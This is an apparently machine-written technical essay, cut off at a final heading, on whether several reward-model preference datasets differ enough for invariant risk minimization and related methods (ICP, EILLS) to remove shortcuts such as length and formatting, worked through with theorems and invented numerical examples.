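# How many and how varied environments invariant learning needs, and whether preference datasets supply them

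## What does invariant learning ask of a set of preference datasets?

Invariant learning is a family of machine-learning methods that compare data gathered under different conditions and keep only the patterns that hold in the same way under all of them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows are on green pasture and most of the camels are in desert, so an image classifier can do well by learning the colour of the ground, but it will then miss a cow on a beach. If pasture appears behind 80% of the cows in one country's pictures and 90% in another's, the difference hints that the pasture is incidental.

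Reward models have the same problem with long answers. A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers use those scores to train the language model. If the scores favour length, the language model learns to pad its answers. Several public datasets exist for training reward models, each with its own prompts, response generators and annotators, so a developer could treat each dataset as a separate set of conditions, or "environment". It is unclear whether three or four such datasets differ enough for the comparison between them to work, since many may share the same biases.

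### Preference pairs and the usual way of training on them

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two responses and a label for the one that an annotator preferred. The reward model $r(x,y)$ gives a number to response $y$ for prompt $x$. To connect these numbers with the labels, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives from a simple rule: if two items have strengths $p_i$ and $p_j$, the first wins with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ turns this into

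$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A gap of zero means even odds, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Write $m$ for the margin, the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry loss on a pair is then

$$\ell(m) = -\log \sigma(m) = \log(1+e^{-m}),$$

which is small when the preferred response scores well above the other. Training a reward model is therefore "logistic regression on reward differences", in the words of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

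Developers commonly merge all their datasets and minimize the average loss over every pair, ignoring which dataset each pair came from. This is called pooled training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM). Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) use it as their baseline in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, with equal weight on every pair, and describe preference data as noisy and often labelled by language models.

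The label records which response won but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) attributes the bias of reward models to this gap, because a model has to infer the reason from patterns across the whole dataset. Length and formatting are such patterns, and they do predict the label. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork v0.2, a merged collection that includes HelpSteer2, OffsetBias and WildGuard. When only one of the two responses had a list-like structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then rewrote responses so that, as far as possible, only one surface feature changed, and compared the choices of preference models with those of people. Across five features, the amount of the feature correlated at +0.36 with the choices of a strong reward model and at −0.12 with human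 choices. Lists were the mildest case, because people liked them too. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on about 15% of the list pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon.

Very little biased data is enough to produce the effect. In an experiment in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a bold response was falsely labeled better than the same response in plain text in 0.7% of the training pairs, and the same was done for lists in 1.4%. A standard Bradley–Terry model trained on the mixture gave the higher score to bold responses 89.0% of the time and to lists 92.5% of the time. Collecting more pairs of the same kind does not fix this. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that preference data leave the true reward underdetermined at any sample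 size, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

### Two datasets that disagree about length

Suppose two preference datasets, A and B, are the same size. The figures here are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. In every pair, one response is correct and the other wrong, and one is longer. Annotators make mistakes, so the correct response wins only 65% of the time in both datasets. The longer response wins 60% of the time in A and 80% in B. Within each dataset, whether the winner is longer is independent of whether it is correct.

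| | A | B | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response wins | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Longer response wins | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Longer wrong response beats shorter correct one | 45% | 68% | 56% |

Pooled training gives a response log(65/35) = 0.62 points for being correct and log(70/30) = 0.85 points for being longer. Length outweighs correctness, so the model picks the longer response in every pair. It agrees with 70% of the labels in the merged data, while a model that scored only correctness would agree with 65%. In a new dataset where longer responses win 40% of the time, the pooled model's agreement with the labels falls to 40%, while the correctness-only model's stays at 65%.

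One could notice the problem without the new dataset by looking at the bottom row of the table. The pooled model gives a longer wrong response a 56% chance of beating a shorter correct one, which is too high for A and too low for B. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) make the same point with two hospitals in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*. If a classifier gives a group of patients a 0.9 probability of illness, but the true rate is 0.85 in one hospital and 0.95 in the other, they would suspect that the classifier relies on a spurious correlation.

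This comparison works without anyone having to name length as the shortcut, which is much of its appeal. That is also a weakness. If longer responses had won 70% of the time in both datasets, length would have passed the test as easily as correctness did. A real virtue would fail the test if A's annotators valued it more than B's did. This can easily happen, because pooled judgements do not represent a neutral human preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the resulting score as a summary of an aggregation rule, which depends on the sampling scheme as well as the loss.

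### The IRM problem and its practical form

Arjovsky and colleagues turned the comparison into an optimization problem, invariant risk minimization (IRM). They split a model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which predicts from those features. The representation elicits an invariant predictor if the same $w$ is optimal for it in every environment. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that, for the logistic loss, this amounts to requiring that the same features have the same expected label in every environment where they occur. For preference data, this means that two pairs with the same features must have the same odds that the first response is preferred, whichever datasets they come from.

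With $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, the IRM problem is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

In the example, a representation that keeps both length and correctness breaks the constraint, because the best weight on length is 0.41 in A and 1.39 in B. Keeping only correctness satisfies it, with a best weight of 0.62 in both. IRM therefore drops length, even though this raises the training loss.

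The constraint is expensive, since it contains a separate minimization for every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 .$$

Here $\Phi$ is the entire model and $w$ is a dummy multiplier on its output, fixed at 1. If $w$ were free, training could shrink the penalty by scaling $\Phi$ down and $w$ up, without changing any predictions.

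The pairwise loss fits in directly. Multiplying all scores by $w$ multiplies every margin by $w$, so the loss on a pair becomes $\log(1+e^{-wm})$. Its derivative at $w=1$ is $-m\,\sigma(-m)$, where $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability that the model gave to the outcome that did not happen. The IRMv1 objective for a reward model is then

$$\sum_e \Big\{\, \mathbb{E}_e\big[\log(1+e^{-m})\big] + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_e[\,m\,\sigma(-m)\,]\big)^2 \Big\}.$$

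The left-hand term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, averaged within each dataset and then summed across datasets, so each dataset counts equally whatever its size. In the penalty, pairs that the model ranks correctly contribute positive amounts and pairs that it ranks wrongly contribute negative ones. These amounts average to zero when the scores are as far apart as that dataset warrants. If the average is negative, the model is overconfident on that dataset and shrinking all its scores would lower the loss, whereas a positive average means that stretching them would lower it. Length therefore affects the penalty only indirectly, by making the model overconfident or underconfident on individual datasets.

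For the pooled model in the example, the average of $m\,\sigma(-m)$ is −0.071 in A and +0.071 in B. These averages cancel, so pooled training stops at this point. IRMv1 squares each average before adding them, so they no longer cancel. Its penalty is about 0.010 for the pooled model and zero for the correctness-only model.

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the loss. At $\lambda=0$ the objective reduces to pooled training. In the example, the pooled model has a total loss of 1.145 and the correctness-only model 1.295, so the objective ranks the correctness-only model higher only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 15. Much larger values are fairly common. For example, the sample code that Arjovsky and colleagues published weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the loss. But a large $\lambda$ can favor a model that gives every response the same score, because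 such a model has zero margins and hence zero penalty, and only the loss term counts against it. Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose $\lambda$.

### Why a single source can never suffice

With only one dataset, the IRM constraint has no effect. Whatever minimizes the total loss is already optimal in the only environment, so IRM gives the same solution as ordinary training.

Arjovsky and colleagues note that splitting the dataset into random halves does not help, because both halves follow the same distribution. If A and B were random halves of the merged data, longer responses would win 70% of the time in each, and the pooled model would have zero penalty in each, so no value of $\lambda$ would change it. In a finite dataset the halves differ a little by chance, but chance shifts the win rate of correct responses about as much as that of longer ones, so the differences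 do not show which feature to drop.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that no method can find the invariant feature from merged data without further assumptions. Their example has a yes-or-no label and two yes-or-no features. In the merged data, the feature $X_1$ agrees with the label 75% of the time and $X_2$ agrees 85% of the time. These data could come from two environments in which $X_1$ agrees 75% of the time in both, while $X_2$ agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. They could also come from two environments in which $X_2$ agrees 85% of the time in both, while $X_1$ agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. The merged data are the same in both cases, but the invariant feature is $X_1$ in the first and $X_2$ in the second. The paper's general theorem extends this result to merged data from multiple environments whenever the spurious features have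 some relation to the label.

They also tested this on images of coloured digits. In one version the invariant feature was the digit's shape, and in a mirrored version it was the colour. EIIL, which infers the environments from merged data, reached 67.2% test accuracy on the first version and 17.8% on the mirrored one. IRM, using the true environments, reached 66.4% and 84.7%. A developer who merges preference datasets and discards the record of where each pair came from would also have to infer the environments.

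### Three questions to keep apart

Keeping that record is necessary but may not be enough. The invariant features must also be identifiable from the data alone, meaning that unlimited pairs from these datasets would single them out. They are identifiable in the example because length is the only shortcut and its win rate differs between A and B. Real responses also vary in lists, bold type, jargon and flattery. If two datasets differ in their bias towards length but have exactly the same bias towards lists, a model could keep using lists undetected. The number of datasets required therefore depends on the number of independent shortcuts.

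Even when the environments determine the invariant features, the IRMv1 penalty may not find them, because it checks only a common rescaling of all the scores, while the IRM definition allows any $w$. Kamath and colleagues constructed such a case, with two environments and unlimited data, in which the strict form of IRMv1 relies on the shortcut more than pooled training does. They used the squared loss and report a similar failure for the logistic loss. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) shows that a nonlinear model can keep the penalty small and still match the pooled solution on inputs unlike the training data. Even without such failures, datasets that differ only slightly produce a small penalty, which the loss term can outweigh.

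Finally, finite data may not show the difference. A sample of 10,000 pairs measures a 65% win rate with a standard error of about half a percentage point, so correct responses will appear to win at slightly different rates in A and B even when the true rates are equal. Exact invariance then tends to disappear. Kamath and colleagues took three environments from which the strict form of IRMv1 had recovered the invariant predictor, and shifted the rates by at most half a point, as sampling might. The strict form then returned the model that outputs zero for everything. With a moderate $\lambda$ the results barely changed, so the practical method tolerates some noise, but it can distinguish length from correctness only if the difference in how often longer responses win is larger than the sampling error.

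## How many environments do the linear theorems require?

Datasets A and B were enough to rule out length because length was the only shortcut in them. When there are several shortcuts, such as length, lists and flattery, a model can mix them in proportions that predict the label equally well in every dataset, even if no single shortcut does. Each further dataset adds a condition that the mixture has to meet. Arjovsky and colleagues describe each new environment as removing one degree of freedom from the space of invariant solutions, and with enough environments no mixture is left. The published theorems give the number of environments needed, but they differ in what they count as degrees of freedom, and their numbers vary widely.

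### Counting every input dimension

Theorem 9 of Arjovsky and colleagues covers linear regression, where the model predicts a number under the squared loss. In environment $e$, the outcome is

$$Y^e = Z_1^e\cdot\gamma + \epsilon^e .$$

Here $Z_1$ are the invariant features and $\gamma$ are their weights, which are the same in every environment. The noise $\epsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1$. The model's input $X$ has $d$ dimensions and is a linear scrambling of $Z_1$ with other features $Z_2$, whose relation to $Z_1$ and to the noise can be anything and can change between environments. The features in $Z_2$ are the shortcuts, and an ordinary regression gives them weight because they carry information about the noise.

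A linear representation keeps some number $r$ of independent combinations of the inputs and discards the rest. This number is its rank. Suppose that a representation of rank $r$ elicits an invariant predictor in all the training environments. By the theorem, the predictor is then invariant in every other environment that fits the model, as long as the training environments are in "linear general position" and there are more than

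$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

of them.

General position rules out environments that repeat one another. At any wrong predictor, the loss in each environment has a slope, a direction in the $d$-dimensional space of weights. The environments are in general position if, for every wrong predictor, these slopes span more than $d-r$ dimensions. A predictor is optimal in every environment for the features it keeps only if all its slopes lie within the discarded directions, which span only $d-r$ dimensions. A wrong predictor's slopes span more than that, so it cannot meet this condition.

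The extra $d/r$ comes from the choice of wrong predictor, which has $d$ coordinates. Each environment beyond the first $d-r$ places $r$ conditions on those coordinates, so excluding every choice takes more than $d/r$ further environments. Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that environments drawn at random from a continuous distribution would be in general position with probability one. Preference datasets are not random draws of this kind, because developers often build them with the same language models and similar instructions.

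With ten inputs, a representation that keeps one feature needs 20 environments and one that keeps five needs 8. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, restate the condition as more than $2d$ environments for $d$ inputs, which covers every rank. These requirements are impractical for a reward model. If its final layer takes 4,000 internal features of a language model as input, a predictor that uses a single combination of them would need 8,000 preference datasets, and one that keeps half would still need 2,003. Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic, and found that two environments were often enough in experiments.

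### Counting only the shortcuts

Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski give a much smaller count in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, this time for classification. Their model starts from a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and generates two groups of features from it:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

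The $d_c$ invariant features $z_c$ have the same mean and variance in every environment. The $d_e$ shortcut features $z_e$ have a mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ that depend on the environment. The model receives a linear function of the two groups, from which it could in principle recover both. It has unlimited data from each environment.

This setup suits preference pairs quite well. Let $y=+1$ mean that the first response won, and let each feature be the difference between the first response and the second. Swapping the responses reverses the label and all the differences, so the two means are opposites. The vector $\mu_e$ gives how much longer, or more heavily formatted, the winning responses in source $e$ are than the losing ones, on average. For a single feature with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the best weight in a logistic model is $2\mu/\sigma^2$. For example, if the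 length difference has mean 1 and variance 1, the longer response wins 84% of the time and the best weight on length is 2.

Theorem 5.1 has two parts, with $E$ for the number of environments:

- If $E > d_e$, then under mild conditions every linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint ignores the shortcuts completely, unless the classifier on top of it is zero.
- If $E \le d_e$ and the shortcut means are linearly independent, there is a representation that satisfies the constraint while keeping $d_e + 1 - E$ shortcut dimensions. Its logistic loss and its error rate are both lower than those of the best invariant predictor.

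In the case described by the second part, IRM will choose the predictor with shortcuts rather than the right one, because it chooses the lowest loss among the predictors that satisfy its constraint. Raising $\lambda$ does not help, because the predictor with shortcuts has zero penalty.

Unlike the count in Theorem 9, the count in Theorem 5.1 does not depend on the size of the input or the rank of the representation. With one real virtue and two shortcuts, Theorem 9 gives six environments for a predictor that keeps one feature, while Theorem 5.1 gives three.

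Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the threshold on synthetic data with three invariant dimensions and six shortcut dimensions. The invariant features alone gave 71.9% accuracy, and the shortcuts allowed 99.8% as long as their relation to the label held. The test data reversed that relation. With up to six environments, IRM mostly failed as pooled training did, although it occasionally found the invariant solution at six. With seven or more, it came close to the best invariant predictor. Even then, they had to tune $\lambda$ and the learning rate carefully, because training otherwise often collapsed to the pooled solution.

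### How two shortcuts can pass for an invariant feature

The proof for $E = d_e$ works by constructing the offending feature. It looks for one direction $p$ in the space of shortcuts such that

$$p^\top \mu_e = \sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu \quad\text{in every environment,}$$

where $\tilde\mu$ is a constant. There are as many equations as shortcut dimensions, and they have a solution because the means are linearly independent. If $p$ has length 1, the combined shortcut $p^\top z_e$ has mean $y\,\sigma_e^2\tilde\mu$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. Its best weight is twice the mean over the variance, and $\sigma_e^2$ cancels, which leaves $2\tilde\mu$ everywhere. The combined shortcut therefore meets the IRM constraint. It also carries information about the label that the invariant features lack, so adding it lowers the loss.

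Suppose there are two shortcuts, length and formatting, each with variance 1. The table gives invented means for four sources, along with the best weight on the sum of the two shortcuts.

| | Length | Formatting | Best weight on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Source 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Source 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Source 4 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

Annotators in source 1 favor length and those in source 2 favor formatting, so the best weight on either shortcut alone changes by a factor of two between the two sources. The sum of the shortcuts has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 2 in both, so its best weight is 1.5 in both. From these two sources, IRM would therefore treat the sum as a mark of quality.

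Now add quality, a real virtue, with mean 0.5 and variance 1 in every source. A model that scores only quality picks the winner in 69% of pairs. One that also scores the sum of length and formatting picks it in 88% and satisfies the invariance constraint. Pooled training produces this second model. The two sources are mirror images, so a linear model trained equally on both gives length and formatting the same weight, and the best such weight is 1.5. The invariance penalty is zero at that weight, so IRM leaves the model unchanged. If annotators in a new dataset mildly dislike both shortcuts, with means of −0.5, this model's accuracy falls to 33%, while the quality-only model's stays at 69%.

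Source 3 changes nothing, because it lies halfway between the other two and the sum has the same mean there. Theorem 5.1 excludes such cases by requiring that no source's mean be an affine combination of the others, meaning a weighted sum with weights that add up to 1. Some of the weights can be negative, so a source can be useless without lying between the others. If source 3 were at (2, −0.5), its annotators would strongly favor length and penalize formatting. The dataset would look very different, but the sum would still have a mean of 1.5.

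Source 4 does rule out the sum, since the sum's best weight there is only 0.8. No other mixture can replace it. A mixture must weight length and formatting equally to have the same mean in sources 1 and 2, and it must give formatting no weight to have the same mean in sources 1 and 4. Both weights are therefore zero.

A simulated example in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives a similar result. With two environments, two feature sets passed as invariant, the first feature alone and both features together. Adding a third environment left only the first feature. In another example, the third environment instead showed that the model needed both features.

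When the variances are equal, as in the table, the same subtraction gives the general count. A mixture of shortcuts is invariant only if its mean is the same in every source, so its weights must be orthogonal to the difference between any two sources' means. $E$ sources give $E-1$ independent differences, which leaves $d_e - (E-1)$ dimensions free, as in the theorem.

One more source may be needed when the variances are unequal. The published proof also needs a condition on the variances, which exactly $d_e+1$ sources cannot meet. For example, if one virtue has mean 1 and variance 1 in both sources, and one shortcut has mean 1 and variance 1 in the first source but mean 2 and variance 3 in the second, then the virtue plus 0.41 times the shortcut has the same best weight, 2.41, in both. Two sources therefore do not remove even a single shortcut. With $d_e+2$ sources, such a mixture has the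 same best weight in every source only by coincidence.

### Five shortcuts and four sources

Real responses have more than two surface features. The sources below have different biases on four of five shortcuts, again with variances of 1.

| | Length | Lists | Bold type | Flattery | Jargon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source P | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Source Q | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
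| Source R | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Source S | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Theorem 5.1 leaves $5+1-4=2$ dimensions free. One is jargon, which has the same bias in every source. The other is the sum of the remaining four shortcuts, which has a mean of 1.8 in every source. The best invariant mixture gives each of these four, including length, a weight of 0.9 and jargon a weight of 0.4. A developer who checked only length might wrongly conclude that the penalty will remove it, because its bias varies by a factor of two.

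That mixture picks the winner in 82% of pairs in every source. A model fitted to the shortcuts of one source alone would be right in 83% to 85% of pairs, so the constraint lowers the shortcuts' accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points. A suitable fifth source would leave one free dimension, and a sixth would leave none.

The mixture does not even need the invariant features. Theorem 5.3 states that with $E\le d_e$ and linearly independent means, there is a predictor that uses only shortcuts, satisfies the IRM constraint, and makes fewer errors than the best invariant predictor in every environment where

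$$\sigma_e\,\tilde\mu > \frac{\lVert\mu_c\rVert}{\sigma_c}.$$

The left side measures how strongly the combined shortcut predicts the label, and the right side measures how strongly all the invariant features together predict it. A further condition, on how unequal the two labels are, always holds for preference pairs in random order. In the example with five shortcuts, the left side is 0.92. If quality again has mean 0.5 and variance 1, the right side is 0.5, so a reward model that ignored quality would be more accurate than one that scored only quality, by 82% to 69%.

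Rosenfeld and colleagues ran simulations to see how often this happens. They drew the shortcut means at random around a common bias that was smaller than the variation between environments. When the shortcuts had variance 1, the left side was close to $\sqrt{d_e-E}$, and the shortcut-only predictor stayed ahead until there were about $d_e-d_c$ environments. With 20 shortcut dimensions and 5 invariant ones, that would be about 15 sources. That figure depends on a typical shortcut being about as informative as a typical virtue, which may not hold for preference data. Still, three or four sources would be well short of it.

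### Which assumptions matter for text

The theorems assume that everything is linear, including the representation. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that this number of environments gives no such guarantee for nonlinear models, and a large reward model is nonlinear.

Gaussian features are probably the least worrying assumption. They simplify the calculation because a mean and a variance then capture the whole relation between a shortcut and the label. A list is either present or absent, so that feature is not Gaussian, but Theorem 9 does not need Gaussian data and requires more environments anyway. Treating the shortcuts as uncorrelated is also unrealistic, since long answers tend to contain more lists. If the correlation is the same in every source, though, the number of environments required does not change, because one can redefine the shortcut dimensions as uncorrelated mixtures of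 the original ones.

Because the theorem assumes unlimited data, a small difference between sources counts as much as a large one. Suppose a third source had means of (0.8, 0.75) instead of (0.75, 0.75). The sum would then have a mean of 1.55 rather than 1.5, and by the theorem this source would be as useful as source 4, where taste is reversed. But with 1,000 pairs, the sampling error of that mean is about 0.045, nearly as large as the 0.05 difference, which would therefore be barely measurable.

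Finite-sample results still require different sources. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) bounds how far the risk of the model IRM selects can exceed that of the invariant model, given enough samples, but it keeps the assumption of linear general position. Adding sources also does not make up for having very few pairs in each one. In *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, Zheng (2026) derives a requirement of roughly $a/E + b$ samples per environment for pooled training, where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the accuracy wanted. Adding sources shrinks only the first term. The bound covers only prediction error, so it does not show whether a model with enough samples would rely on shortcuts.

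Both theorems also concern cases where the shortcuts carry information about the label that the invariant features lack. Ahuja and colleagues show that classification can fail differently when the invariant features already determine the label. In their example, the label equals one yes-or-no feature, and a shortcut agrees with that feature more than half the time, at a rate that varies between environments. Any classifier that gives the real feature more weight than the shortcut makes no errors in training, so IRM with the error rate as its loss cannot choose between these classifiers, even with infinitely many environments. Ahuja and colleagues think that most human-labelled datasets are of this kind, because people label a cow by its shape and ignore the pasture. Preference data seem different, because the labels are noisy and annotators appear to like lists for their own sake, as Bharadwaj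 and colleagues found when they rewrote responses. Theorem 5.1 is therefore more relevant to formatting, though perhaps not to a feature that annotators ignore but that tends to accompany good answers.

For text, the most important assumption is that the sources share a mechanism, meaning that quality has the same relation to the label in all of them. Sources 1, 2 and 4 were enough to remove length and formatting when quality had a mean of 0.5 in source 4. If that mean is 0.3 instead, the better response wins 62% of the time in source 4 rather than 69%, and quality becomes a third feature that varies. The three sources then leave one invariant mixture of the three features, 3.5 times quality minus length minus formatting, which has a mean of 0.25 in every source and picks the winner in only 53% of pairs. With a suitable fourth source, the exact constraint would remove this mixture too and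 leave a model that gives every response the same score.

Careless annotators could produce this difference without disagreeing about quality. In the regression setting of Theorem 9, the amount of noise can vary between environments because noise does not change the best prediction. But with preference labels, random mistakes pull the win rate towards 50%, which lowers the best weight on quality.

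Annotators also disagree about quality. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) extracted interpretable features from seven preference datasets and estimated how each feature changed a response's chance of winning, with length held constant. In LMArena, where users vote between chatbots, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. Informal language raised the win rate by 7 points on Reddit, while a neutral, formal tone raised it by 9 in PRISM, which collects conversations about values and controversial topics.

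Some of this conflict comes from differences between the prompts. Whether a refusal is a good answer depends on whether the request is dangerous, and a reward model that reads the prompt could learn that rule. These differences would not explain all of the conflict, because LMArena users often voted against refusals in favor of toxic content. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so they measured preferences where agreement is likely to be lowest.

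They also found two features that predicted preference consistently across datasets: a direct, on-topic response and structured formatting instead of prose. The size of these effects may still differ between datasets, and the IRM constraint is sensitive to such differences. But an invariance penalty applied to these sources would be more likely to remove the refusal of harmful requests than to remove formatting.

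## When can two or a few environments be enough?

The requirement of more than $d_e$ environments applies to IRM with linear models. Several other results need far fewer, in some cases two. They either limit the combinations of shortcuts that a model may use or use more information about how the environments differ. Each adds an assumption, and most also need a training method other than IRM.

### Choosing among named features

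Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced invariant causal prediction (ICP) in 2016 to choose among features that have already been measured, such as a response's length, number of lists and factual accuracy. ICP assumes that the outcome depends directly on a few of these features, called its direct causes. Environments differ through interventions, which may change any feature but not how the outcome depends on its direct causes. Preference datasets could therefore use different prompts and language models, but their annotators would have to judge in the same way.

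ICP tests, for every subset of the features, whether the outcome's distribution given that subset is the same in all environments. It returns the features that appear in every subset that passes. As *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) describes, ICP guarantees, with a chosen probability such as 95%, that every feature it returns is a direct cause. But it may miss some causes or return nothing.

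How many environments ICP needs depends on which features the interventions change. Suppose an outcome $Y$ has one cause, $X_1$, and one effect, $X_2$. If a second environment changes the spread of $X_1$ and the strength of $Y$'s effect on $X_2$, in general only the subset containing $X_1$ alone passes the invariance test, so two environments are enough. If the second environment changes only $X_2$, $Y$ has the same distribution in both environments, so the empty subset passes and ICP returns nothing.

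When the two responses in a preference pair appear in random order, the first one wins half the time in every dataset. The empty subset of features therefore passes ICP's invariance test, and ICP returns no features however many datasets there are.

Fan and colleagues avoid this with a method called environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS), which looks for the subset that predicts best among those that pass. It minimizes

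$$\sum_e \mathbb E_e\big[(y-\beta^\top x)^2\big] \;+\; \gamma \sum_{j:\,\beta_j\neq 0}\ \sum_e \Big(\mathbb E_e\big[(y-\beta^\top x)\,x_j\big]\Big)^2 .$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary squared loss. For each feature $j$ with a non-zero weight, the penalty measures whether the prediction error is correlated with that feature in any environment. If it is, a different weight would reduce the error in that environment.

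Given unlimited data and a large enough $\gamma$, the method finds the invariant features if, for every set of features that includes a shortcut, the best weights differ between at least two of the environments. Fan and colleagues show that two environments can meet this identification condition, however many shortcuts there are. When the condition holds, the estimate improves with sample size as fast as in ordinary regression.

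The earlier example with length and formatting shows why fewer sources can be enough. Given sources 1 and 2, IRM kept the sum of the two shortcuts. EILLS instead keeps or drops each feature separately. The best logistic weights on length and formatting are (2, 1) in source 1 and (1, 2) in source 2. The best weight on either shortcut alone also differs between sources, and adding quality does not remove the difference. Only quality by itself has the same best weight in both, so two sources are enough where the linear theorem required three. EILLS has a finite number of subsets to consider, and the weights on a subset that contains a shortcut match only by coincidence, whereas a linear representation can combine the shortcuts in whatever proportions make the weights match.

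*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a coincidence, in which $X_2$ equals $0.5Y$ plus noise in one environment and $2Y$ plus noise in the other. The relation is four times as strong in the second, but the best weight for predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ is 0.4 in both. Predicting from $X_2$ also gives exactly the same total squared error as predicting from the real cause, so EILLS could not distinguish between them. With an outcome variance of 1, this coincidence happens only when the two strengths, here 0.5 and 2, multiply to 1.

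A more likely problem is a shortcut that does not change between environments. In the five-shortcut example, sources P and Q differed on length and lists but had the same bias towards bold type, flattery and jargon. With only P and Q, EILLS would keep all three of those shortcuts. Adding R and S would remove bold type and flattery, leaving only jargon.

### Two environments that determine an answer IRMv1 misses

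Kamath and colleagues found a case in which IRMv1 relies on a shortcut more than pooled training does. It is an abstract version of the coloured-digits task with just two yes-or-no features. In preference terms, let $x_1=+1$ if the first response is the correct one and $-1$ otherwise, and let $x_2=+1$ if the first response is the longer one and $-1$ otherwise. The label $y$ is $+1$ if the first response wins and $-1$ otherwise. The correct response wins 90% of the time in both sources, while the longer one wins 80% of the time in one source and 75% in the other.

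The two features have only four combinations of values, so a representation can group them in only finitely many ways. Kamath and colleagues computed the average label for all 15 possible groups. Any grouping that uses length to predict the label gives different averages in the two sources. Only the predictor based on correctness and the one that always outputs zero satisfy the full definition of IRM. The result would be the same for any two distinct environments of this kind.

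IRMv1 checks a weaker condition. Consider a predictor $f=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ trained with the squared loss. Let $a=0.8$ be the average of $x_1y$, and let $b_e$ be the average of $x_2y$, which is 0.6 in one source and 0.5 in the other. The penalty is zero when

$$w_1^2+w_2^2+2w_1w_2\,a\,b_e \;=\; w_1a+w_2b_e \qquad\text{in both sources.}$$

Subtracting one equation from the other and dividing by the difference in $b_e$ leaves

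$$2a\,w_1w_2 = w_2 .$$

The penalty fails at this step. The intended solution is $w_2=0$, which removes length. But the equation also holds for any $w_2$ if $w_1=1/(2a)=0.625$. Substituting that value back gives $w_2=\pm0.33$, so $0.625x_1+0.33x_2$ relies on length but has zero penalty in both sources.

The weights are not optimal in either source, because a larger weight on correctness and a smaller weight on length would lower the loss in both. IRMv1 misses this because it checks only whether scaling both weights by the same factor would lower the loss, and under that change the two errors cancel exactly. EILLS would detect it, since its penalty squares each feature's error before adding them.

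The predictor that uses length also has the lower training loss, so the strict form of IRMv1 selects it. In a new source where the longer response wins only 10% of the time, the length predictor's loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for pooled training and 0.18 for the predictor based on correctness. More sources of the same kind would not help, because each adds an equation that the length predictor's weights already satisfy. Those weights also keep the lower loss as long as longer responses win more than about 72% of the time in every source.

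This exact failure is unlikely in a reward model. With the squared loss, the extra solutions exist only if the invariant feature agrees with the label more than 85% of the time. With the logistic loss, which reward models use, the threshold is about 92%, and preference labels are rarely that consistent with any single feature. But the penalty imposes only one condition per source, however many features there are, so errors can cancel in more ways when a model has many features. More generally, Kamath and colleagues prove that if the features take finitely many values and the environments vary smoothly with some parameter, almost any two environments determine the predictors that satisfy the full definition. For predictors that satisfy only the rescaling condition, their proof needs a continuum of environments.

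### The price in computation

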